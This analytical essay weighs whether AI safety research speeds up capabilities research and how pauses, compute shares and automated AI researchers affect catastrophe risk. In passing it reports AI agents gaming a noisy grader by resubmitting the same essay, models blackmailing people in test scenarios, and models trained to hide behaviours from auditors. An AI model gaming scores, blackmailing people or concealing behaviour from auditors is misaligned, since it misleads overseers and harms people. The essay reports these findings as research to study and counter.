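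AE Studio accepts that the market won't fund everything. In *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI*, it compares alignment to solar power, whose cost fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. Sustained research and public support helped lower the price before solar power could compete by itself. AE Studio wants governments to support neglected alignment research in the same way. One commenter asked whether officials could distinguish this research from capabilities work that companies had relabelled to win the subsidy.

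## The view that safety needs its own researchers, compute and time

Some people want to protect safety research from capabilities research rather than tie the two together. They think the flow of knowledge from safety to capabilities is harmful, because it brings dangerous systems closer, and that the flow in the other direction is too weak to rely on. So they want safety research to have its own staff and computing power, and capabilities to advance slowly enough for safety work to be finished in time.

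### The order in which technologies arrive

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that people try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy he called differential technological development. Even if people can't prevent a technology, they may be able to influence what comes before it. A vaccine against an engineered virus, for example, is worth much more if it exists before anyone can make the virus.

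Applying this principle to AI means comparing safety knowledge at each level of capability rather than in each year. In the growth equations, a return flow from safety to capabilities leaves more safety knowledge in any given year but less at each level of capability.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* applies the principle to single projects. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask whether a project improves safety more than ordinary progress would have. Their example is anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. Among ordinary image classifiers, the more accurate ones tend to be better at this, so a method that raises accuracy and anomaly detection together in the usual proportion leaves a model no safer than it would have been by default. Hendrycks and Mazeika favour other methods, which improve anomaly detection with little change in accuracy.

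They are wary of training models on what users prefer, because users prefer smarter models. They suggest training on more lasting values instead, such as friendship and other things people value for their own sake.

### Proposals to slow capabilities research

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that capabilities were running vastly ahead of alignment. AI had taken more than sixty years to get that far, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He also argued that researchers couldn't learn from their mistakes with superhuman AI, because the first serious mistake would kill everyone. If he is right, the flow of knowledge into safety research is weakest where researchers most need it, because the most informative experiments would be too dangerous to run.

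Yudkowsky wanted a worldwide halt to large training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) likewise proposes holding back superintelligence until people can develop it safely. It acknowledges that this would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and would create some risk of authoritarian control. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, describes the plan as roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development, partly to gain time to solve alignment.

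The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, offers American regulators four options:

- a temporary pause on making the most capable models more capable
- minimum shares of computing power for outside customers (say 70%) and for safety research (say 25%)
- a rule that companies may use AI for AI research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months earlier
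- a limit on each company's monthly risk of catastrophe, as judged by outside assessors

The paper favours the risk limit but expects it would be the hardest option to run well. The rule on older models would ideally exempt safety research. That exemption would make AI labour more useful for safety relative to capabilities, which would raise a_S relative to a_C in the growth equations.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) prefers a conditional version, in which companies would shift resources only if automated AI research crossed a threshold of severe risk. Those resources would go either to making the automated research safer or to spreading existing AI.

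In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits of their own in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and said developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold (Downes, 2026). Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Downes thinks this amounts to having no limits.

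That depends on what raises the limits. If they were tied to safety knowledge, safety research would determine how fast capabilities grow. In the earlier example with an inflow of 0.5, no return flow and both βs at 1, capability knowledge grew by 10% a year and safety knowledge by 7%. If regulators let capability knowledge double only when safety knowledge had doubled, both would grow by 4% a year. Each extra percentage point of growth in safety input would add two points to the growth of both fields, so a company that wanted to improve its models quickly would have a strong reason to hire safety researchers. A limit tied to confidence gives a much weaker guarantee, because confidence can rise without any gain in knowledge.

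### How knowledge lowers the hazard in Gan's model

Gan works out what extra compute and time for safety might be worth. The model follows one company from the point where AI has fully automated its software engineering to the point where AI beats top human experts at virtually everything. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Safety knowledge grows at the rate

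dS/dt = σ(F) × y(s)

Here s is safety research's share of the company's compute, normally 5%. σ(F) is the knowledge that a month of research adds at that share, when capability is F. The multiplier y(s) adjusts for other shares:

y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05)

So half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute. A company might, for example, learn by studying how its models behave in use. The other half has diminishing returns, and a company has to quadruple safety's share of compute to double that part of the learning.

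Safety knowledge then reduces the monthly hazard of losing control of AI:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the danger of using systems of capability F, and the term with k(F) is the danger of making a more capable one. Knowledge multiplies both by e^(−S), so adding 0.69 to S halves every later hazard.

In the baseline, σ is 0.086 a month, so a year of research at the usual share of compute adds 1.03 to S and multiplies later hazard by about 0.36. By the same formula, a year with 15% of compute would multiply it by about 0.25. A year with no dedicated compute would still multiply it by 0.60, so much of the reduction comes from time rather than dedicated compute.

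Gan stresses that these are scenario inputs, not measurements. The model starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then chose σ so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower that chance to 40%. The project had guessed 40% for a different policy, the limit on monthly risk. If the guess had been 30%, a year of research would multiply the hazard by about 0.25, and if it had been 50%, by about 0.49.

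### Taking the compute from customers

If the extra safety compute is diverted from serving customers, capabilities research continues at full speed and each new capability arrives on its original date. The table shows the baseline results when customers receive 11.5% less service over the 18 months, a loss of about two months' worth.

| Rule | Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
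| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| One change of share | 25.8% for about a year, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | Over a third at first, falling to 5% after about 15 months | 51.0% |

Customers lose the same amount under each of the last three rules. Spending early works better because compute is scarcer and models are weaker at the start, so customers lose less then, and nearly all of the danger is still to come. In this scenario, three-quarters of it falls in the last three months. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the best of these rules lowers it to 14%.

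The result depends on early knowledge keeping its full value for later models. When Gan assumes knowledge from the start loses half its protective effect by the end, the risk at full speed is 87%, and a constant safety share of 14.5% lowers it only to 77%. People who think the worst failures appear only in very capable models would expect something closer to this case.

The AI Futures Project draws nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. It wants to gain most of the extra time late, when haste is most dangerous and smarter AI systems can help with alignment. The disagreement is partly about the inflow, φ_S, which Gan's baseline leaves out. By Gan's formulas, the case for putting safety first and customers later can reverse only if σ rises more than about 3.2-fold over the period. Models become ten times as useful to customers in that time. If we count that as a tenfold gain in capability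 knowledge, the case can reverse only if φ_S is above 0.5.

Safety compute can also come from capabilities research. In the baseline, each percentage point moved this way delays the final system by about three days and cuts the hazard 25% more than a point taken from customers, because safety researchers get more time as well as more compute. But customers then wait longer for better models, and for the compute that will be released when capabilities research ends. Which source is better depends on how much of that released compute customers can use, and on the share of its compute the company devotes to capabilities research. If that share is above about 64%, the compute should come from capabilities research however much customers can use. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers.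 That figure includes free users and some safety work, so the share for capabilities research could be below 64%.

Slowing capabilities research helps only if safety researchers learn enough in the time gained. If they were less than about 16% as productive as in the baseline, slowing down alone would raise the risk, because people would live with dangerous systems for longer. At about 16% of baseline productivity, a year of safety research at the usual share would cut later hazard by only about 15%, compared with 64% in the baseline.

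### When safety work speeds up capabilities

Gan then assumes that each unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capabilities research. If a regulator has already fixed the shares at 50% for capabilities research and 14.5% for safety, this spillover brings the final system forward by about six days and raises the chance of catastrophe only slightly, from 58.1% to 58.7%.

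The larger effect is on how much customers lose because of the commitment. An earlier finish gives them better service sooner, which makes up for part of that loss. A regulator who knew about the spillover could therefore take more compute for safety at the same total loss to customers, and bring the risk down to about 53%. A regulator who fixed the shares without knowing about it would end up with a risk more than five percentage points higher than necessary. This regulator would thus gain more from finding out whether safety work speeds up capabilities than from finding out how productive safety research is.

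The return flow can raise or lower the risk, depending on what is held fixed. If the shares are fixed, it raises the risk a little. But if the limit is how much customers will give up, the return flow offsets some of what they lose to extra safety research, and the lowest risk the regulator can reach falls from 58% to 53%.

Spillover from safety research to capabilities matters much more once regulators restrict capabilities research. The AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% of compute it allots to safety would help capabilities as much as another 5% spent directly on them, the same one-fifth ratio. In Gan's equations, an extra 5% speeds progress by about 5% if a company already spends 50% of its compute on capabilities research. The project's rule leaves only 5% for capabilities research, so the spillover doubles the effective amount and speeds progress by 41%.

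Auditors can't easily tell safety research from capabilities research, so the project proposes making companies publish the code and results of work done with their safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. The project acknowledges that companies might keep their newest methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant. Publication would then protect against the return flow from safety to capabilities partly by weakening the inflow from capabilities to safety.

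### Safety compute in a race

Giving safety research more compute can also make companies race harder. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the same equations for safety knowledge and hazard, but with three competing companies. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three, but each company counts only its own loss. Arriving early improves a company's chance of leading the market.

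| | Share of compute for capabilities research | Months to the final system | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| The same race with 25% for safety | 75% | 15.8 | 53.6% |
| Best common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Best common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

(The 15.8 months comes from Gan's formula for arrival dates.) If companies with a 25% safety share had kept capabilities research at 50%, the risk would have been about 46% by the same equations. But extra safety knowledge makes speed less dangerous, so they go faster, and the risk is 53.6% instead. They also stop serving customers, which they can do only because the model leaves customer revenue out of their goals. Real companies would probably speed up less.

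The table supports the claim that safety research needs time as well as compute, and suggests that a company can't gain much of that time alone because it would fall behind rivals that slow down less or not at all. Landymore reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. In Gan's baseline, six weeks of safety research would cut later hazard by about 11%.

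The third row represents a country acting alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so an American rule could gain roughly a year, while an international agreement might gain decades. The last row is not a good target, because the calculation doesn't include what customers lose while they wait.

### What a pause does to the inflow

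A pause in capabilities research also stops new knowledge from spilling over into safety research. Safety researchers get no better models to study and no better tools, so a pause might slow the work it is meant to help.

It does, but not by much at first. The table compares continued growth with a complete pause in capabilities research, using the earlier example with an inflow of 0.5 and safety input growing by 2% a year. Both stocks start at 100.

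| Years | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability knowledge without a pause | 100 | 165 | 272 | 739 |
| Safety knowledge without a pause | 100 | 142 | 201 | 406 |
| Capability knowledge with a pause | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Safety knowledge with a pause | 100 | 137 | 177 | 272 |

After ten years of the pause, safety researchers have about 12% less knowledge than they would otherwise have had. They still benefit from everything they received before it began, and lose only the further gains. Meanwhile, the capability they have to make safe is little more than a third of what it would have been. With an inflow of 1 instead of 0.5, the loss of knowledge after ten years would be about 30%.

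So a pause is bad for continued growth, because the growth rate of safety knowledge falls from 7% towards 2%, but good for sufficiency. This holds only if safety researchers can still make progress with the models they have. Smooth equations can't represent questions that researchers can't study until a particular kind of model exists. If the most important questions are like that, a long pause leaves them unanswered, and safety researchers have to start on them when capabilities research resumes.

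Safety researchers might have less time after a pause than before it if chips keep accumulating in the meantime. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months and the pace of capabilities research rises with the square root of compute. After a one-year pause, capabilities research would restart with four times the compute and go twice as fast. The AI Futures Project has the same worry about international agreements, whose collapse could release years of unused compute at once.

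### The backlog of safety work

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika respond to researchers who say they must advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems. They argue that people could already make progress on many neglected, important problems with existing models, and that safety researchers can let everyone else advance capabilities and use the results later.

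The two answers suit different circumstances. Leaving capabilities work to others is an argument for a one-way spillover, and it holds only while others continue that work. In a pause, safety progress depends on the backlog of research that doesn't need stronger models.

Wen and colleagues describe a shortage of alignment researchers, which is some reason to think the backlog of research ideas is large. If staff are the bottleneck, hiring would do more for safety in the next few years than having better models to study. But many of those ideas might teach researchers little about superhuman systems, and researchers will probably pursue the best ones first. The argument is weaker if much of the useful work needs frontier models.

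A backlog is also worth starting on early for reasons that have little to do with growth rates. Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* cites an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that about 75% of safety-critical decisions occur early in a system's development. The internet's first protocols, for example, were designed without built-in security, which has caused problems ever since. Safety knowledge gained after the early design decisions may be correct but too hard to apply.

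### Accepting some return flow

A strict rule against safety research that adds to capability knowledge would exclude some of the most valuable safety work. Suppose one project would raise safety knowledge by 10% and capability knowledge by 2%, while another would raise safety knowledge by 1% and leave capability unchanged. If each doubling of capability requires 1.6 times as much safety knowledge, the 2% gain raises the amount needed by about 1.4%. The first project leaves people much better off than the second, but the rule would allow only the second.

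Hendrycks and Mazeika mostly avoid this problem because their main advice is to improve the balance between safety and capability. They recommend avoiding capability gains altogether only to researchers who want to be especially cautious. Even the milder advice can mislead if the balance is measured as a simple ratio of safety gains to capability gains. That ratio would rank the second project above the first because the second adds no capability. A better measure subtracts from the safety gain the extra safety knowledge that the capability gain makes necessary, though this requires estimating how steeply that need rises with capability.

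The AI Futures Project proposes a way to proceed without such an estimate. Regulators would first set a minimum share of compute for safety research at about 5%, low enough that they could accept all of it going to capabilities in practice. They would adjust the publication rules until the work produced safety progress without much capability progress, and only then raise the minimum to something like 25%.

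## How much safety research depends on advances in capabilities

The three views disagree first about φ_S, the percentage by which safety researchers become more productive when capability knowledge rises by 1%. The companies' arguments imply that φ_S is large, while a long pause is easier to defend if it is small. With diminishing returns, a one-way spillover guarantees matched growth only when φ_S is at least β_S. Published evidence shows that safety research benefits from capability progress, but not whether φ_S is that large.

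### How often safety results need a frontier model

The broadest evidence comes from a 2026 analysis of 521 AI safety papers and blog posts published between 2019 and 2025, taken from reviews of the field for 2023, 2024 and 2025. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how much each one's main result depended on the most capable AI models of its time. It scored 477 of them and left the other 44 unscored because there was too little evidence.

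| Score | Meaning | Example | Share of the 477 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result needed no experiments on AI models | A mathematical definition of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a goal's measure) | 12.4% |
| 2 | Smaller, older or specialised models were enough | A defence against unforeseen failures, tested on Llama-2-7B and two smaller models | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models helped, but weaker ones also showed the main result | A test of whether models would blackmail people in invented scenarios | 32.9% |
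| 4 | The result needed a frontier model | Deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules | 2.7% |

A paper that used a frontier model did not automatically score 4. The blackmail study tested some of the best models of 2025, but the weaker DeepSeek-R1 also used blackmail in 79% of the main trials. For 64.4% of the results, a frontier model was neither necessary nor an important help.

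Highly cited papers depended more on strong models. Among the 96 scored papers with the most citations per year, 7.3% needed a frontier model and 47.9% benefited from stronger ones. Frontier companies contributed to 36.3% of the papers with known affiliations, but to 52.0% of the highly cited ones. This fits the companies' claim that access to the best models leads to important safety work, although their papers may also be cited more because the companies are famous.

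The differences between subfields were larger. All 43 papers on theory scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 on interpretability. Of the papers on evaluations and benchmarks, 62.5% scored 3. Control and monitoring, where researchers design ways to supervise models that may be working against them, had the highest share of frontier-dependent results, at 8.9%. A model too weak to evade supervision is a poor test of these methods. A pause in capabilities research would therefore probably slow work on control and evaluations more than work on theory or interpretability.

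Safety research became more dependent on stronger models around 2023. The share of results scoring 1 or 2 fell from 88.0% in 2019–2022 to 61.3% in 2023, then barely changed through 2025. The arrival of capable chatbots is a likely cause. But the sample comes from reviews for 2023 and later, so it includes only the older papers that reviewers still considered worth listing, which may account for some of the shift.

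The author labelled ten papers by hand and agreed with the AI classifier on five. On the other five they differed by one level, and the classifier usually gave the higher score. None of the ten scored 4, so this check does not test the accuracy of the frontier-dependent category. In a separate test on 100 papers, instructions that favoured finding frontier dependence raised that category only to 5%, while the share scoring 3 ranged from 30% to 40% depending on the instructions. The finding that few published results need a frontier model is therefore fairly robust, but the share that benefits from stronger models is approximate.

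The sample also leaves out unpublished work at the companies, where research is most likely to depend on frontier models. Because the analysis only describes the models used for each result, it cannot show how much safety knowledge researchers would have produced if capabilities had advanced more slowly.

### Benefiting from progress without needing the frontier

φ_S can be high even if few safety results depend on frontier models, because researchers who use a two-year-old model still benefit from all the capability progress that went into it. Llama-2-7B was well behind the frontier when researchers tested their defence on it in 2024, but it did not exist in 2019.

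Suppose capability knowledge doubles every year, and safety researchers always use models two years behind the frontier. They work with a quarter of current capability knowledge. If φ_S is 0.5, the lag halves their productivity, but their productivity still grows by 41% a year, as fast as it would with the newest models. The field would therefore depend heavily on capability progress even though none of its results would need a frontier model. If capability research paused, safety researchers would continue to receive better models for another two years.

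The reverse is also possible. A tester who runs the same checks on every new model always needs frontier models, but may learn no more per hour than with earlier ones. In that case φ_S is zero for this work, even though every paper from it would score 4.

The flat trend since 2023 is similarly ambiguous. The scores compare each paper's models with the frontier at the time, and the frontier has advanced a long way. Safety researchers may have switched to better models while staying about the same distance behind the frontier, as in the example, which would suggest a high φ_S. Or they may have continued to do work for which model quality hardly matters, which would suggest a low φ_S.

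### From reasoning models to deliberative alignment

A safety method can need a frontier model at first and then spread to much weaker ones, as deliberative alignment did. Deliberative alignment relied on a capability advance, o1, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's safety researchers then used this ability to teach the model their rules.

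In earlier methods, including RLHF and Constitutional AI, the model never learned the text of the safety rules. Developers used the rules to label answers as good or bad, and the model had to work out the desired behaviour from the labels. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a more direct approach in four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give it requests along with the relevant safety rules, and collect its reasoning and answers. A second model that knows the rules filters out the bad ones. Then delete the rules from the requests.
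3. Train the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason about them unprompted.
4. Improve its reasoning with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that can see the rules.

The second step works only if the model can already reason well about a rule it is given. This step also removes the need for people to write example answers.

In OpenAI's tests, o1 was better than GPT-4o and leading models from two other companies at refusing disguised harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. These models differed from o1 in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from deliberative alignment. In one example, a user sent an encoded request for help hiding payments from the police. The model decoded it, recognised the trick and refused. A model that couldn't decode the request would not have needed this protection, so the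 capability gain helped solve a problem that it had partly created.

Other researchers have since applied the method to small open models, using stronger reasoning models as teachers. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested seven teachers and six students, the smallest with half a billion parameters. The safest teachers did not always produce the safest students, and weak teachers seriously damaged their students. One 14-billion-parameter student lost about half of its general performance after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

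The students also kept some unsafe habits from before the training. When they gave an unsafe answer, their internal state tended to resemble that of the original model. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore had each student generate eight answers and chose the one whose internal state least resembled the original's. This reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks, but lowered scores on two tests of general ability by about 8% and 11%.

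By April 2026, a method first shown on a frontier model was running, though with gaps, on models far behind the frontier. The method depended on models that could reason. Only a frontier developer could supply these in 2024, but they were widely available two years later. A long pause that began before reasoning models existed would probably have prevented this work, but researchers could have continued it during a pause that began in 2025.

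### From language models to automated auditors

Interpretability has benefited more gradually from advances in capabilities. Researchers can split a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, but one model can have more than a hundred thousand of them. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) traces automated explanations back to 2023, when researchers used language models to describe what individual neurons respond to. Later systems could run their own experiments, and some now search for hidden behaviour.

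For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent did best with black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but several tools that worked well by themselves did not make the agent more successful. Models that were better trained not to confess were also harder to audit.

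These results suggest that automated auditing currently gains more from the agent's general ability than from specialised interpretability tools. If so, this work depends more on knowledge from capabilities research than on knowledge from earlier safety research. However, a more capable audited model could cancel some of the gain if it is also better at hiding its behaviour.

### AI agents as safety researchers

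Several experiments in 2026 gave AI agents whole research projects. Their results mainly concern a_S, the effect of capability progress on safety labour.

In April, Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements of chatbot answers. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weaker model, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct judgements. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

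The agents could submit unlimited attempts to the scoring system, so some of the 0.97 may come from fitting that particular test. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on code, still twice the human result. The second-best method made performance on code worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

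*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a second experiment, which covered ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to disguised harmful requests. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on small open models for up to 48 hours. According to Anthropic, their methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's safety score and a perfect one. The best method for each failure also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

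Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal for each one. But the researchers had up to eight hours per idea and no chance to test or revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, and this difference may matter more.

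Agents did worse at interpretability. Tan and colleagues asked ten of them to find which of 131,072 features in a language model best represented a given concept. The best agent scored 65.8, against 85.6 for features chosen by experts. Agents were nearly as good as experts at finding features that respond to the right texts, but much worse at finding ones that change what the model writes. Some misread their own evidence. Claude Opus 5, for example, chose a "Portuguese" feature that had responded more strongly to an English sentence.

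| Task | Agents | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Training a strong model with a weak teacher, chat | 0.97 | 0.23 (two researchers, seven days) |
| Reducing deception | 85% of the gap closed | 20% (average of six researchers' proposals) |
| Finding features inside a model | 65.8 | 85.6 (features chosen by experts) |

Tan and colleagues found that more capable agents tended to do better at finding features, with a rank correlation of 0.80 between the agents' scores and a general index of AI capability. This is good evidence that capability helps with this kind of safety research, but a rank correlation doesn't measure how much it helps. Claude Opus 5 scored only about three points higher than Claude Opus 4.8, whose score had a standard deviation of more than five points across three runs.

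### Who chooses the problem and the score

Chen and colleagues found that starting from a human researcher's idea made no difference to the agents' results. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studied the creation of new benchmarks, found that people were still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. The two findings are compatible if agents are good at improving a score but still need people to choose a score worth improving.

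A poorly chosen score can make the agents' work almost useless. When Chen and colleagues had agents work on a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads), the best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap on the other by 12%.

Agents can do even worse when their work has no reliable score. In another experiment, Claude agents collected evidence for an essay, and a language model scored the results. After about 150 submissions, the essay had barely changed. The agents had noticed that the scores were noisy, so they kept resubmitting the same text, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

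Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. The resulting model closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same kind of audit that produced these scores. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were also close in general ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

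This resembles one step in the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, in which each generation of AI agents helps people align the next. But their version of the plan must end with a reliable estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, and scores on ten known failures can't provide that. Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow when failures appear only in tasks that take days, because each experiment will take much longer.

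### How to estimate φ_S

None of these results gives a value for φ_S. The best way to measure it would be to give comparable research teams the same safety problems and vary only the age of their AI models. Assigning the models at random would keep the teams' skill and existing safety knowledge equal on average. Each team's size and computing budget would be fixed, so that extra labour didn't count as higher productivity.

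The experiment should vary the models that teams study separately from the models that help them:

| Models to study | Models used as tools | What a comparison with the first row measures |
|---|---|---|
| Two years old | Two years old | – |
| Current | Two years old | The benefit of better models to study |
| Two years old | Current | The benefit of better instruments |
| Current | Current | Both benefits together |

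The outcome would be the number of hours a team needs to reach a fixed standard, such as closing half of the safety gap on an unseen benchmark. Hours are better than scores for this purpose because a score can't rise above 100%. Suppose teams take 100 hours with the old models and 64 with the current ones, which makes them about 1.56 times as productive. If capability knowledge quadrupled in those two years, then

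φ_S = log(1.56) / log(4) ≈ 0.32

If β_S is 1, an inflow of this size would give a long-run pace ratio of only 0.32 unless safety research also received more people or AI labour.

This value and the pace ratio both depend on which index is used, but the growth in safety researchers' productivity (25% a year in the example) does not.

Newer models are also trained on more recent safety papers, and researchers could mistake this safety knowledge for an inflow from capabilities. They could reduce the problem by giving every team the same literature and choosing problems that nobody had solved when the newest model finished training. They should also include problems without a clear score. Independent experts could grade those results, along with some deliberately flawed ones to measure how often the graders miss mistakes.

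A separate experiment could estimate a_S by running agents from several generations on the same problems for the same number of agent-hours, then adding the effect of cheaper or more numerous agents. Chen and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks, which would make the experiment fairly easy for known failures. They also ran a rough test of the safety field's self-spillover. Agents working on flattery closed 29.4% of the gap with a review of earlier research and 20.7% without one, though each figure comes from a single run. A full estimate of β_S would also have to measure how much harder the remaining problems become as researchers solve the easier ones.

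Repeating the main experiment with each new generation of models would show whether φ_S is falling. But a trial lasting a few weeks would miss methods that take longer to invent, as deliberative alignment probably did. To capture those, researchers could compare safety teams that first gained access to reasoning models when open ones were released with company teams that already had similar models. If both groups' output had followed the same trend before the release, any larger rise among the newly equipped teams afterward would be an estimate of the longer-run inflow.

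## How much safety research has advanced capabilities

The arguments for and against two-way transfer both depend on φ_C, the percentage by which capabilities researchers' productivity rises when safety knowledge grows by 1%. Safety research has clearly helped capabilities research at least once, through learning from human feedback. The other well-known examples are weaker, and people still disagree about how much even human feedback helped.

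### Human feedback, from simulated robots to ChatGPT

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying to increase a score, called the reward. Programmers can easily write a score for winning a board game, but not for scrambling an egg well, and a badly chosen score can teach a system to do something nobody wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had the system learn the reward from people instead. A person watches two one- to two-second clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to score behaviour in a way that predicts these choices, and the system trains to increase that score. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback.

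The paper's stated aims were to reduce the mismatch between what people value and what AI systems pursue, and to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a ready-made score. Paul Christiano later said that he mainly wanted to prepare for more ambitious safety methods, such as debate. These also rely on expensive human judgements, and most researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training on such judgements was impractical.

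The basic idea was older. Christiano and colleagues list research on learning from human ratings or rankings going back to 2011, and they describe their approach as basically the same as one other researchers published in 2012 and 2014. Their main contribution was making that approach work with large neural networks and much more complex behaviour.

OpenAI's safety researchers then spent several years adapting the method to language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's own answers. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on it.

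On requests like those OpenAI's customers send, raters preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Reinforcement learning for the largest version used less than 2% of the computing power of GPT-3's original training. The work also improved safety, since InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 when it was supposed to rely on a given text.

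The small model was better at doing what people asked, but the raters' preference doesn't mean it knew more than the large one. The training initially made the large model worse on several standard tests, including translation, and Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original kind of training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much more computing power ordinary training would have needed to produce the same gains. Their estimate was more than 3,900 times as much for following instructions and more than 130 times as much for some other language tests. On many language tests there was no gain.

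Comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 also overstates how much companies gained from this research. In 2021, Google had published FLAN, a model trained to follow written instructions through ordinary supervised training on existing language tasks. Raters much preferred InstructGPT to OpenAI's own version of FLAN, and chose InstructGPT about 73% of the time over a GPT-3 trained only to imitate the contractors' examples. Without human-feedback research, companies would probably still have had models that followed instructions, but the models would have been worse.

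OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had also trained with human feedback, in November 2022. That was more than five years after the first paper but only eight months after InstructGPT.

### Christiano and his critics

Two months later, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano argued that RLHF had not yet mattered much commercially, because imitating good answers works nearly as well and companies had other ways to fix obvious faults. He argued that others would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. He also expected safety researchers to cause only a small part of capability progress, since they were few and weren't trying to speed it up. His "wild" guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period. He thought it might have brought powerful AI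 forward by a few days.

A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. The critic thought ChatGPT had brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3. He expected that a chatbot trained only on examples of good conversations would get a similar reaction, because ChatGPT was easy to use and most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

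The disagreement shrank when they compared numbers. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that, though another commenter thought the total was inflated. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, arguing that the new money would go more directly to building general AI than most AI investment does, and that there was some chance the race would matter enormously.

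These estimates are mostly about money, so they are more relevant to research input, R_C, than to φ_C. The critic feared that money attracted by a safety technique was going to capabilities research.

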